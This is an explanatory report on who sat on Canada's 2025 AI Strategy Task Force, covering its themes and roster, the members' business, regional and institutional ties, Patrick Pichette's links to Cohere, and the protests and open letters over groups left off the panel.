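# Who Sat on Canada's 2025 AI Strategy Task Force

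## What was the Task Force, and who was assigned to which theme?

The AI Strategy Task Force was a temporary panel of 28 people who advised the Canadian government on a new national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Evan Solomon, Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, named 26 of them on 26 September 2025 and had added two more by early December. Each member took one of eight themes, such as infrastructure or security, asked their professional contacts for ideas, and wrote separately to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that ran the exercise. The government launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, and the Task Force's work was then over.

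### The 2017 strategy and the hurry to replace it

Canada already had a national AI strategy and was the first country to launch one, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament. The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2017 began as a science program. Its first $125 million (all sums are in Canadian dollars) went to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto, and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. The purpose was to recruit top researchers and keep them in the country, according to Hemmadi's *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy* (2025), an article for the business news site The Logic. A renewal in 2021 added $443.8 million, including $185 million for programs to help commercialize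 the technology. By December 2025 the total had reached about $742 million, according to ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), its briefing notes for a hearing with Solomon.

Solomon's case for a new strategy was that Canada had the scientific lead but needed to turn it into commercial products. He called this the "real challenge" when he spoke to members of Parliament (MPs) in February 2026, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research*. The official record of the same hearing, the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2026), shows that the Prime Minister had asked him to speed up the strategy "by almost two years" out of concern for sovereignty. By sovereignty, Solomon meant Canada's capacity to choose where it builds its technology and to keep the resulting intellectual property at home.

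That figure is hard to reconcile with Solomon's earlier account. In September 2025, he said the update had been due at the end of 2026, according to *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force* from BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. He was then promising to deliver it at the end of 2025, which would have been a year early. The government launched the strategy in June 2026, about six months early.

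### From the announcement to AI for All

Solomon announced the panel on 24 September 2025 at All In, an AI conference in Montreal, but did not name its members. Global News' *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, minister says* (2025) reported that it would have about 20 representatives of industry, academia and civil society. Two days later, at the Empire Club in Toronto, Solomon named 26 members and said they would have 30 days. He told the audience that government too often suffers from "pilot-itis" and "committee-itis", and that a short deadline would keep the policy from going out of date before it appeared.

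The government called the 30-day consultation a national sprint. It ran from 1 to 31 October and included an online questionnaire for the public. Members were to report in November, according to ISED's launch release, which the trade site Motion and Mechatronics reprinted as *Government of Canada Launches AI Strategy Task Force and Public Engagement* (2025). The strategy was to follow by the end of the year.

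The strategy did not come out by the end of 2025. In its briefing notes for Solomon's hearing on 3 December, ISED still gave that target in one passage but promised the strategy "over the coming months" in another. On 2 February 2026, the department published the members' reports and its own digest of the whole consultation, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), usually called the Summary of Inputs. Solomon told MPs the same day that he would launch the strategy that quarter, but he missed that date too.

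The legal scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, took the February publication as a sign that the original timelines were "simply unrealistic". That seems fair for the strategy's timeline but is less certain for the members', because ISED's December notes describe their input as already received and the submissions as under review. Some of the delay probably arose inside the department after the members had submitted their input.

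Prime Minister Mark Carney launched AI for All at Toronto General Hospital on 4 June 2026. The strategy has six pillars, which do not correspond one to one with the Task Force's eight themes. Carney summed up its principles as trust, opportunity and sovereignty. He set a target to raise AI adoption from about one in ten to nearly two thirds by 2034, and promised nearly $350 million to expand the three institutes. The transcript, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, does not mention the Task Force. ISED now says the panel has completed its mandate. Three other federal advisory bodies continue: the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, and the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which Carney launched in October 2026.

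### The 28 members

Published counts of the membership differ because they date from different moments. The plan was for about 20 members. Solomon presented a list of 26, and two later additions brought the total to 27 and then 28. Sarah Ryan, a researcher at a public-sector union, and Doyin Adeyemi, a graduate student, were added after critics objected to the original list. The table follows the final roster in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, with each member's post as the department gave it, lightly condensed.

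| Theme | Member | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent (4) | Michael Bowling | Computer science professor and principal investigator, Reinforcement Learning & Artificial Intelligence Lab, University of Alberta; research fellow, Amii; Canada CIFAR AI Chair |
| | Arvind Gupta | Professor of computer science, University of Toronto |
| | Diane Gutiw | Vice-president and global AI research lead, CGI Canada; co-chair, Advisory Council on AI |
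| | Gail Murphy | Vice-president for research and innovation and computer science professor, University of British Columbia; vice-chair, Digital Research Alliance of Canada |
| Adoption across industry and governments (3) | Olivier Blais | Co-founder and vice-president of AI, Moov.AI; co-chair, Advisory Council on AI |
| | Cari Covent | Strategic advisor on data and AI; technology executive |
| | Dan Debow | Board chair, Build Canada |
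| Commercialization (3) | Adam Keating | Founder and chief executive, CoLab |
| | Michael Serbinis | Founder and chief executive, League; board chair, Perimeter Institute |
| | Louis Têtu | Executive chairman, Coveo |
| Scaling champions and attracting investment (4) | Ajay Agrawal | Professor of strategic management, University of Toronto; founder of Next Canada and of the Creative Destruction Lab |
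| | Ben Bergen | President, Council of Canadian Innovators |
| | Patrick Pichette | General partner, Inovia Capital |
| | Sonia Sennik | Chief executive, Creative Destruction Lab |
| Safe AI systems and public trust (4) | Doyin Adeyemi (added later) | JD/MBA candidate, University of Toronto; 1834 Fellow |
| | Taylor Owen | Founding director, Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy |
| | Joelle Pineau | Chief AI officer, Cohere |
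| | Mary Wells | Dean of engineering, University of Waterloo |
| Education and skills (4) | Alex Laplante | Vice-president, cash management technology, Royal Bank of Canada; board member, Mitacs |
| | David Naylor | President emeritus and professor of medicine, University of Toronto |
| | Sarah Ryan (added later) | Senior research officer, Canadian Union of Public Employees |
| | Natiea Vinson | Chief executive, First Nations Technology Council |
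| Infrastructure (3) | Garth Gibson | Chief technology and AI officer, VDURA |
| | Marc Etienne Ouimette | Board chair, Digital Moment; member of the OECD One AI Group of Experts; affiliate researcher on sovereign AI, Bennett School of Public Policy, Cambridge University |
| | Ian Rae | President and chief executive, Aptum |
| Security (3) | Shelly Bruce | Distinguished fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation |
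| | James Neufeld | Chief executive and founder, samdesk |
| | Sam Ramadori | Co-president and executive director, LawZero |

Current titles don't always show the experience that made someone an obvious candidate. Bruce is listed as a think tank fellow, but she used to run the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Gibson is a former chief executive of the Vector Institute, and Pichette was chief financial officer of Google. *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders*, Hemmadi's (2025) report on the naming of the panel, lists these earlier posts. Members' themes also don't always match their employers' fields. ISED assigned Ramadori to security rather than safe AI, although his organization, LawZero, is a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe AI systems.

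### How the members worked

ISED gave each theme three or four questions, 26 in all, and put the same questions to the public. Some were open-ended, such as how much sovereign computing capacity Canada would need, and in what form, which ISED asked the infrastructure members. Others assumed a goal. The commercialization group's first question was how Canada could grow globally competitive AI companies "while retaining ownership, IP and economic sovereignty". ISED asked the scaling group what supports would make Canada's industrial champions "own the podium", a phrase Canadians know from Olympic sport. All three questions on safe AI concerned trust, and one also covered addressing the technology's risks.

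Members then consulted their own networks and wrote up their views. According to ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the 28 members produced 32 reports, since some contributed more than one. BetaKit (2026) counted nearly 350 pages in total and described the result as a "fractured but urgent" road map. The process made such divisions likely because members did not have to settle their differences. They wrote no joint report and held no vote, so no recommendation carries the authority of the Task Force as a whole.

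The closest thing to a collective statement is therefore ISED's own digest, the Summary of Inputs, which attributes ideas to "several experts" or "many reports" without names or numbers. It attributes a call for sovereign infrastructure to "numerous experts", but that theme had only three members, so the department evidently pooled reports from across the panel. Finding out how many of the 28 members supported a proposal, or which ones, requires reading the individual reports.

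ISED prepared the digest partly with AI. Its staff built a system that used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the public's responses and identify common themes. Human reviewers checked the output, and staff took the same approach to the member reports. The Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026) records an MP challenging Solomon about this on 5 February 2026. Solomon distinguished the members' reports from the 11,000 or so public responses, which the government had analyzed with AI. He said of the members' reports, "I read those personally", and added that his team had read them too. The two accounts are compatible, but a listener could have thought that only people had processed the member reports.

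### Selection, rules and the standing Advisory Council

Very little is public about how Solomon chose the members. At the launch he said that places had been in high demand and that the list was balanced in "all sorts of ways", with people from across the country, though "it ain't going to be perfect". In February he told MPs only that "We selected 28 members". When the Conservative MP Tony Baldinelli asked at the same hearing why the panel had no one from the electricity and nuclear industry groups, Solomon said that questions about energy had come up in the reports anyway, without addressing the selection.

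In the launch release, ISED gave the Task Force's mandate in one sentence, describing it as "mission-focused" and "time-limited", with members making recommendations in their respective areas of expertise. ISED does not appear to have published selection criteria, terms of reference or any statement on whether members were paid.

In the same release, ISED contrasted the Task Force with the Advisory Council, which has advised the government on AI since 2019 and was to continue while the new strategy took effect. ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence* sets out the council's rules. Individual members serve unpaid two-year terms and may not represent their employers or use the position for their own gain. They must avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest and withdraw from discussions where necessary, and the minutes record each withdrawal. The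 council meets four to six times a year, and both the council and ISED must approve any report before publication. Any similar conflict-of-interest rules for the Task Force are not public.

A few people sat on both the council and the Task Force. Gutiw and Blais, the council's co-chairs, were on the Task Force, as was Vinson, who is among the eleven council members listed in ISED's *Member biographies*, updated in 2026. That list also includes the heads of Mila, Vector and Amii, who were not on the Task Force.

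## How were industry, research and the regions represented?

Companies and investment firms employed 12 of the 28 members, more than any other kind of organization but fewer than half the panel. Another five members led business groups, ran programs for startups, advised firms or invested in them, bringing the number with business ties to 17. Either count is defensible, so whether business members were a majority depends on which ties are included.

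### Counting by job and by business ties

The count by job takes the first post that ISED listed for each member and asks what kind of organization it belongs to:

- **Companies and investment firms (12):** Blais, Covent, Gibson, Gutiw, Keating, Laplante, Neufeld, Pichette, Pineau, Rae, Serbinis and Têtu.
- **Universities (8):** Agrawal, Bowling, Gupta, Murphy, Naylor, Owen, Wells and one student, Adeyemi.
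- **Other bodies (8):** Bergen, Bruce, Debow, Ouimette, Ramadori, Ryan, Sennik and Vinson.

ISED named no employer for Covent, but she counts as industry because it called her a technology executive and she had been head of AI at the retailer Canadian Tire. Owen counts as an academic because his centre is part of McGill University. The "other" group includes a union, a think tank, a nonprofit laboratory and an Indigenous technology organization.

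Several people in the university and "other" groups also work closely with business. Hemmadi's report on the naming of the panel gives fuller biographies than the official roster, and five members stand out:

- Bergen was president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for growing technology companies.
- Debow, a former vice-president of the e-commerce company Shopify, chairs Build Canada, a policy group with roots in the technology industry.
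- Sennik runs the Creative Destruction Lab, a program that helps startups grow.
- Agrawal founded that program and also co-founded an investment firm, Intrepid Growth Partners.
- Ouimette appears on the roster as chair of Digital Moment, a charity, but he also founded the consultancy Cardinal Policy and used to handle AI policy for Amazon Web Services.

The total of 17 counts only current ties. It would be higher if it included past jobs, since Ramadori used to run BrainBox AI, a Montreal startup, and Bowling was once a research scientist at DeepMind. Vinson could also be added, because Hemmadi groups her council with the technology industry's organizations. A broader definition of academic ties would raise the university total from eight to ten by including Pineau, a professor at McGill, and Ouimette, who is affiliated with Cambridge.

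| Theme | Members | Company | University | Other | With business ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adoption across industry and governments | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Commercialization | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Scaling champions and attracting investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Safe AI systems and public trust | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Education and skills | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
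| Infrastructure | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Security | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **28** | **12** | **8** | **8** | **17** |

The totals understate how much members' backgrounds differed by theme. All 13 members assigned to adoption, commercialization, scaling and infrastructure had business ties, compared with four of the 15 assigned to other themes. Six of the eight university members worked on research or safe AI. ISED therefore asked people with business ties about funding, buying and building AI, and asked mostly academics about research and public trust. Members could go outside their themes, though. Covent, who was assigned to adoption, proposed a national system for investigating AI accidents.

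No more than half of the members worked for companies, but most had a professional stake in the growth of technology companies. That stake is a better guide to some of the advice than their jobs are. Bergen and Debow, for example, both fall under "other bodies" in the count by job, yet both argued against broad new AI rules, a position that *Canada's AI task force is split on how to deal with the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2026) associates with industry.

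The broader count can also mislead. It includes Agrawal as an investor and a founder of startup programs, but in his report he asked the government to fund five "moonshots" on social problems such as long waits for medical care, arguing that "markets alone will under-invest in experimentation". Neufeld, who runs a company, complained that grants tie up talent in "zombie" businesses.

Two members had changed jobs by the time ISED published the reports. BetaKit's February 2026 review, *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*, lists Covent under Microsoft and Bergen under the CVCA, the association of Canada's venture capital and private equity investors. Neither move changes the totals, but Covent's linked the panel to one of the foreign companies that some members wanted Canada to rely on less.

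### The national AI institutes

No serving head of Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute was on the Task Force, although the three institutes were central to the 2017 strategy. Amii had the most direct link, through Bowling, a research fellow there who holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post funded by the national strategy. Vector's only link was a past one, through Gibson.

The official roster lists Pineau only by her job at Cohere, a Toronto AI company, and does not show her connection to Mila. When Cohere announced her hiring in August 2025, it described her as a core member of Mila and said she would work from its Montreal office. Cohere had formed a partnership with Mila a month earlier (Mila, 2025). The task force therefore had a member who knew Mila well, but no one whose job was to represent it.

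The institutes did approach the minister directly. In July 2025, two months before Solomon named the panel, they and CIFAR asked him for $434 million. Hemmadi (2026) obtained the proposal through an access to information request and reported on it in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*. The largest item was $186 million to extend the research chairs through 2036. The rest was $108 million for commercialization programs, $75 million for a fund to invest in scientists' companies, and $65 million for administration. The institutes warned that after March 2026 Canada would be unable to recruit more AI researchers under the strategy.

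The government did not act on the proposal in its November 2025 budget, but members of the Task Force supported parts of it. Bowling called the chairs program an "AI talent factory" and asked the government to expand it. Naylor wanted to keep supporting all three institutes, but to direct any further federal money for higher education toward putting AI to use. The strategy of June 2026 then included funding for roughly 70 more research appointments, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, so the institutes evidently kept the government's support even though they were absent from the panel.

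### Members by province

ISED's roster does not give members' provinces, so the table below places members by where their listed organization is based, or by their own office if that is known to be elsewhere, as with Pineau. The table therefore shows workplaces rather than homes. The population shares are approximate. The last column comes from the public consultation, in which 3,132 respondents told ISED where their organizations were. The shares ISED published add up to less than 100%.

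| Province or region | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | Share of the 28 | Share of population | Share of consultation respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 12 | up to 3 | 43–54% | 39% | 39% |
| Quebec | 6 | up to 3 | 21–32% | 22% | 8% |
| British Columbia | 2 | up to 1 | 7–11% | 14% | 21% |
| Alberta | 2 | 0 | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 1 | 0 | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Manitoba and Saskatchewan | 0 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 3% |
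| Nova Scotia, New Brunswick and Prince Edward Island | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| The territories | 0 | 0 | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |

The members clearly tied to Ontario are Adeyemi, Agrawal, Bergen, Bruce, Debow, Gupta, Laplante, Naylor, Ryan, Sennik, Serbinis and Wells. Four of them are from the University of Toronto. Quebec has Blais, Owen, Pichette, Pineau, Ramadori and Têtu. Murphy and Vinson work in British Columbia, and Bowling and Neufeld work in Alberta. Keating counts for Newfoundland and Labrador because his software company, CoLab, is from St. John's.

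Five members are harder to place:

- **Covent** had no listed employer, though her career at Canadian Tire points to Ontario.
- **Rae** runs Aptum, a Toronto company, but founded CloudOps in Montreal.
- **Gibson** works for VDURA, an American data storage company, and his Canadian connection is his time at Vector in Toronto.
- **Ouimette** chairs a Montreal charity but has several other affiliations.
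- **Gutiw** works for CGI, which has its head office in Montreal, but she appears to be based in British Columbia.

None of these five cases changes the main pattern. Ontario and Quebec have about 61% of the population but supplied at least 18 members and perhaps as many as 23, or 64% to 82% of the panel. Ontario was over-represented however these cases are counted. Quebec was close to its share or above it, and the two western provinces were below theirs. British Columbia's shortfall is larger when compared with the public consultation, where the province accounted for about a fifth of the respondents who gave a location.

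Solomon's spokesperson said the panel had "a diverse group of folks from across Canada", according to Darpan Magazine (2026). This is true in that members came from both coasts, but they represented only five of the ten provinces. The provinces and territories with no member have about 12% of Canada's people, equivalent to three seats.

Regional representation can reasonably be judged by measures other than population. Canada's AI researchers and companies cluster around Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton, partly because the 2017 strategy put its institutes there, so a panel of AI specialists would tend to come from those cities. But the new strategy was also supposed to spread AI through the rest of the economy. Members recommended concentrating on agriculture and natural resources, among other industries, yet no one on the panel worked in Saskatchewan or Manitoba, where farming and mining are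 major industries. The standing Advisory Council's terms of reference call for "a diversity of regions", but no such requirement was published for the Task Force.

### Advice that touched members' own organizations

Many members recommended measures that could help their own employers or programs. Sennik asked the government to "supercharge" existing startup networks and named her own. Murphy, a vice-president at the University of British Columbia, proposed one or two new research hubs, including one in that province. Bowling, who holds a chair, recommended expanding the chairs program. Rae, who runs a cloud services company, wanted a law requiring foreign cloud providers to hand operational authority over critical services to a Canadian entity.

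*Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a proposal from Serbinis, the founder of the health technology company League, for $9 billion in new investment funds. He also wanted the government to designate a handful of companies as "Canadian global champions" and guarantee them contracts. Neufeld, whose company samdesk sells alerts about breaking events, recommended picking a few AI firms as defence champions. Têtu also called for support for homegrown champions. His company, Coveo, has signed a memorandum of understanding with the federal government, according to The Logic, and Solomon said such agreements "are leading toward contracts".

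Such overlaps are hard to avoid on a panel of practitioners. Sennik knows how startup programs work because she runs one, and Bowling can judge the chairs from experience. Members did not always favour their own sector. Keating, a startup founder, wanted two federal lenders to stop investing directly in startups, although he also proposed abolishing capital gains tax for founders and staff at small companies. The practical question is whether readers of each report could tell what its author stood to gain.

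### Patrick Pichette and Cohere

Pichette's overlap is the best documented because his investments, his directorship and his advice all involved one company, Cohere, which sells large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, to businesses and governments. Pichette was a partner at Inovia Capital, a Montreal venture capital firm that had led a US$270 million financing round for Cohere in 2023. On 14 August 2025, Cohere announced a further US$500 million round led by Inovia and Radical Ventures, and said Pichette would join its board. The same announcement introduced Pineau as chief AI officer, and six weeks later both were on the Task Force.

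The exact date Pichette became a director does not appear to be public. Hemmadi (2025) reported that he was joining the board as part of the investment. Research Live's *Cohere adds to leadership after $500m funding round* said he would start after the round was completed, and the round had two closings in 2025. McIntyre (2026), in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*, dates the round to September. Pichette may therefore not yet have been a director when Solomon named the panel on 26 September, but his appointment was already public, and he had probably joined the board by the time he submitted his report in November.

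In that report, Pichette urged the government to name Cohere as Canada's "national LLM champion" and to give it contracts worth more than $1 billion each in the public service and defence. He also wanted the eight largest pension funds to put 1% of their assets each year for five years into a new venture capital fund for advanced technology. The first proposal would have benefited a company in which his firm was a major investor, and the second would have brought more money into his industry.

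ISED's roster identified him only as a general partner at Inovia. No published rule required Task Force members to declare their interests. The Advisory Council's practice of withdrawing from discussions would have been hard to apply to a panel whose members wrote separately, but members could easily have declared their interests at the top of each report. Journalists supplied the information instead, and BetaKit labelled Inovia "a Cohere investor" beside its summary of his advice.

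In September 2026, Carney chose Pichette to lead Digital Transformation Canada, a new federal agency that is meant to modernize government services, speed up the use of AI in the public service and use federal purchasing to support Canadian technology companies. On 29 October, the government announced that it would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, as part of a $7 billion funding round that valued the company at $35.7 billion. *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada’s government takes a stake* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Inovia invested again in this round. Cohere committed to keeping its headquarters in Canada and investing at least $1.7 billion in Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030.

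No available evidence shows that Pichette's advice led to this investment. Federal support for Cohere predated the Task Force. The government finalized up to $240 million for the company's computing project in March 2025 and signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere on AI services for government that August (Government of Canada, 2025, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*). Pichette had recommended large contracts, whereas the government bought a stake. Several other members had also asked for national champions. Solomon explained the investment by saying that public stakes help stop such companies from leaving the country (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*).

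The terms of the deal are still partly secret. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the Canada Development Investment Corporation, a federal body that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose what the government had agreed to. Lucy Hargreaves, a representative of Build Canada, the group Debow chairs, also criticized Ottawa, saying it was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies.

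On 19 November 2026, Pichette appeared before the House of Commons committee on government operations. Conservative MPs asked whether he stood to benefit from federal support for Cohere, and one of them, Dan Mazier, raised Pichette's Task Force report. Pichette said he had left Cohere's board when he took the government job and had not been in contact with the company since. He acknowledged that he had known over the summer, before his appointment, that Cohere and the government were discussing an investment. He said he had played no part in Inovia's latest investment, and that the agency's new chief operating officer would handle any decisions involving Cohere.

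Pichette had also resigned from Inovia but remained a "passive shareholder", according to CP24's *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026). He was working with the federal ethics commissioner and setting up a blind trust, in which someone else would manage his investments without telling him what they were. He told the committee he had no idea whether Inovia still had money in Cohere, although the financing announcement three weeks earlier had named Inovia as an investor.

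These steps reduce the conflict but don't remove it. A blind trust would prevent Pichette from managing his holdings, but he would still know what went into it and could gain from a rise in Cohere's value until the trustee sold. Leaving Cohere to the chief operating officer keeps Pichette out of individual decisions about the company, but the agency he runs still makes them.

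## Who was left out, and what did protest change?

None of the 28 members held a post concerned mainly with the environment, human rights, privacy or the arts. The original 26 also included no one from a union and, as far as the minister's office could confirm, no one who was Black. The government filled both of those gaps within three weeks, though protest seems to have prompted only the appointment of a Black member. It did not act on critics' larger requests for more time, a different panel and a different questionnaire.

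### Scassa's critique and the roster

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, published one of the first detailed critiques of the task force's membership, *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*. She called the members talented and public-spirited but said the list was "clearly skewed towards rapid adoption". She inferred that the government had already settled on a strategy and wanted recommendations to support it.

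ISED's roster supports her claim that few members specialized in the ethics or social science of AI. It lists no ethicist, sociologist or law professor, and five of its eight university members came from computer science, engineering or medicine. Owen, who directs a centre on media, technology and democracy, was the clearest exception. Agrawal, a professor of strategic management, also counts if social science includes business research.

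Scassa was also right that the original list had no expert in labour or the environment. Ryan's arrival soon filled the labour gap, but the criticism continued to appear in the press. On 7 October 2025, the Canadian Press quoted it in an article, carried by the Saskatoon radio station CKOM, that also mentioned a union representative on the panel. The task force never gained an environmental expert, although three members were advising on infrastructure, including data centres that use large amounts of power.

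As Scassa said, only three of the 26 members worked on safety and public trust, but six of the eight themes had three members and the other two had four. The imbalance came mostly from the choice of themes. Half the panel worked on adoption, commercialization, scaling and infrastructure, while six members worked on safety and security, the two themes that covered most of the risks of AI. One of the three safety members, Pineau, was also an executive at an AI developer.

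Scassa also objected to having members consult their own networks, which she said "sounds a lot like insider networking". People's professional contacts often resemble them, so gaps in the panel could easily carry over into the advice. She doubted that these private conversations would leave records that the public could request under the Access to Information Act.

ISED later published all the member reports and the raw data from the public consultation. Scassa welcomed this in 2026 and said it should become standard practice. Readers can now see what each member recommended, but not whom the member consulted, unless the member chose to say so.

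### The cultural sector and the humanities

On 6 October, a coalition from the cultural sector told the House of Commons heritage committee that it was disappointed to have no representative on the panel, despite the threat AI poses to the sector. Jennifer Pybus, who holds a research chair in data, democracy and AI at York University, told the Canadian Press that she would have liked more civic groups and humanities scholars.

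Pybus was cautiously optimistic about the strategy at that point, partly because the government seemed to recognize that Canada needed to own its digital infrastructure. Within about a month, she had signed an open letter rejecting the consultation.

### How Sarah Ryan and Doyin Adeyemi joined

The panel had 27 members by 7 October, according to the Canadian Press, with the addition of Ryan from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE). The government does not appear to have explained the addition. Scassa had complained about the lack of labour experts, but no available evidence shows that this led to Ryan's appointment, and Ryan may have accepted an invitation late. Some later accounts describe all 27 as original members.

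Although CUPE had a member on the panel, it complained in a letter to Solomon that the process was rushed and had excluded other unions, civil society organizations and researchers on work, privacy and human rights. In its own submission, the union asked for limits on using algorithms to manage workers and for a research observatory on AI and work. Ryan's theme was education and skills, and the ideas BetaKit picked out from her report all concern training. CUPE therefore seems to have made much of its case for workplace rules from outside the panel. When the strategy came out in June 2026, CUPE objected in *Liberal AI strategy puts Big Tech ahead of workers* that the strategy did nothing to strengthen income protection for people who lose their jobs to AI.

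Gideon Christian, a University of Calgary law professor who studies racial bias in AI, began the protest over Black representation, which he describes in an essay for Policy Options. Christian saw no Black members among the 27 and asked Solomon's office about it. The office replied that it had "not received confirmation" that any member identified as Black. He then posted all 27 portraits on LinkedIn, where they got more than 100,000 impressions, and worked with Black academics, professionals and allies on a letter to Carney and Solomon, which they sent on 15 October with 60 signatures.

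The government added Adeyemi, a Black student of law and business at the University of Toronto, the same day, according to *‘A clear act of tokenism’* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. Protest was probably the reason, but the search may have begun before the letter, since the government is unlikely to have found and appointed someone within hours. Christian's earlier question or his LinkedIn post may have prompted the search.

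The article's title is Christian's description of the appointment. He complained that Canada had many Black AI experts, but the government had chosen someone whose background, in his view, did not show substantial expertise in the field. He said he did not object to including a student. He refused to make a submission to the consultation. Jake Effoduh, a law professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, also said the issue was what Black scholars could contribute, not "symbolic inclusion".

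Neither Adeyemi nor the government appears to have answered the charge in public. In her report, Adeyemi recommended an audit of the government's AI systems and their effects on equality. She also proposed an AI equity commission that would include members of Black, Indigenous and other racialized communities and have the power to conduct audits, as Hemmadi reported. Her report put racial bias before the minister in some detail, which counts against the idea that her place was purely symbolic, but it doesn't explain why the government passed over more experienced candidates.

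Criticism continued after Adeyemi joined. In February 2026, *Canada's AI strategy risks further propagating anti-Black racism*, an editorial in the McGill University student newspaper The Tribune, said the panel lacked "meaningful Black representation". In June, Afowork wrote in *Without Black Voices, Canada's AI Strategy Is Already Broken* that she had seen no Black faces in a photo of the 27 members. She did not mention Adeyemi, who had become the 28th member eight months earlier.

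### Three open letters

Civil society groups issued two more open letters around the end of October. They differed from the 15 October letter, and from each other, in what they asked for.

| Letter | Signatories | Main request | Attitude to the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black scholars and allies, 15 October | 60 | Black members with relevant expertise | Wanted to be included; Christian made no submission |
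| Civil society and human rights groups, late October | 41 organizations and 123 individuals at first | A later deadline, a new panel and a new survey | Boycott |
| Our Voices, Our Future, around the end of October | Leaders of several nonprofits | A civil society council alongside the Task Force | Offered to work with the government |

The boycott letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), had the most signatories, including both Canadian sections of Amnesty International, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) and the digital rights group OpenMedia. Christian and Pybus signed as individuals. One CUPE local signed, but the national office did not. The signatories said the survey used leading questions and put business interests first, and that the panel lacked human rights and civil liberties representatives. They listed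 AI harms, including workplace surveillance, wrongful arrests, sexual deepfakes and data centres' heavy use of water and energy.

The government met none of the signatories' three requests. It closed the consultation on 31 October as planned, kept its survey and added no one to the panel after Adeyemi. The signatories had asked for a deadline of 2 February 2026, the day ISED published its summary of the responses. If the department had again needed three months to analyze the responses, it would have finished in early May, a month before Carney launched the strategy. The schedule would have been tight, but the later deadline would not necessarily have delayed the launch.

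The third letter, *Canada's AI—Our Voices, Our Future*, was milder. Its backers praised the government for moving quickly and wrote, "We're not asking for delay—we're asking for better design." They proposed a standing council of civil society groups, Indigenous peoples, labour, disability advocates and others. It would have shared control over how the government measured participation and over benchmarks for trust and safety, before the Task Force's recommendations became final. The letter also asked for a plain-language assessment of how each recommendation would affect marginalized communities, jobs and the environment.

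The backers included leaders at the Ontario Nonprofit Network and the Centre for Social Innovation, according to *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*, an article in Future of Good, a news site that covers the nonprofit sector. The site asked ISED and Solomon's office about the campaign but did not hear back before publishing. ISED does not list a civil society and communities council among the federal advisory bodies continuing after the Task Force.

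The letter's description of the Task Force as "industry-dominated" is easier to defend if members' business ties count as well as their employers. The letter also listed Indigenous peoples among the groups left out, although Vinson, who heads the First Nations Technology Council, was a member from the start. Alex Tveit, who spoke for the campaign, was more accurate when he told Future of Good that there were "almost no seats" for Indigenous peoples and several other groups. No Inuit or Métis organization appears on the roster. In her report, Vinson asked for $5.2 billion to improve First Nations' internet connections and for a share of federal AI computing funds for Indigenous governments and organizations.

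### The People's Consultation on AI

The groups behind the boycott launched the People's Consultation on AI in January 2026. They invited anything from notes on a neighbourhood discussion to expert analysis, and provided guides for organizing local meetings. BCCLA's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI Today* (2026) quotes CUPE's national president, Mark Hancock, as a supporter, so the union backed the alternative process while having a member on the official panel.

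The organizers had planned to close on 15 March but continued until 23 March. A week later they sent the results to Carney, Solomon and Industry Minister Mélanie Joly, with copies to other ministers and several parliamentary committees. In their covering email, which a participant, Marita (2026), forwarded to a mailing list, they wrote that these groups had stayed out of the official consultation in protest and for lack of capacity. They also wrote that the boycott letter had 275 signatories by then.

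The consultation drew 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. Several concerned job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory equity and human rights assessments for AI in the public sector, and one discussion group suggested taxing companies that benefit from adopting AI. Others raised the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police.

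These 65 submissions are not directly comparable with the official total of more than 11,000, because some came from organizations and 12 reported on group discussions. The organizers asked the government to acknowledge receipt, but no public reply is available. Ministers had the submissions two months before the strategy's launch, but there is no evidence that they used them.

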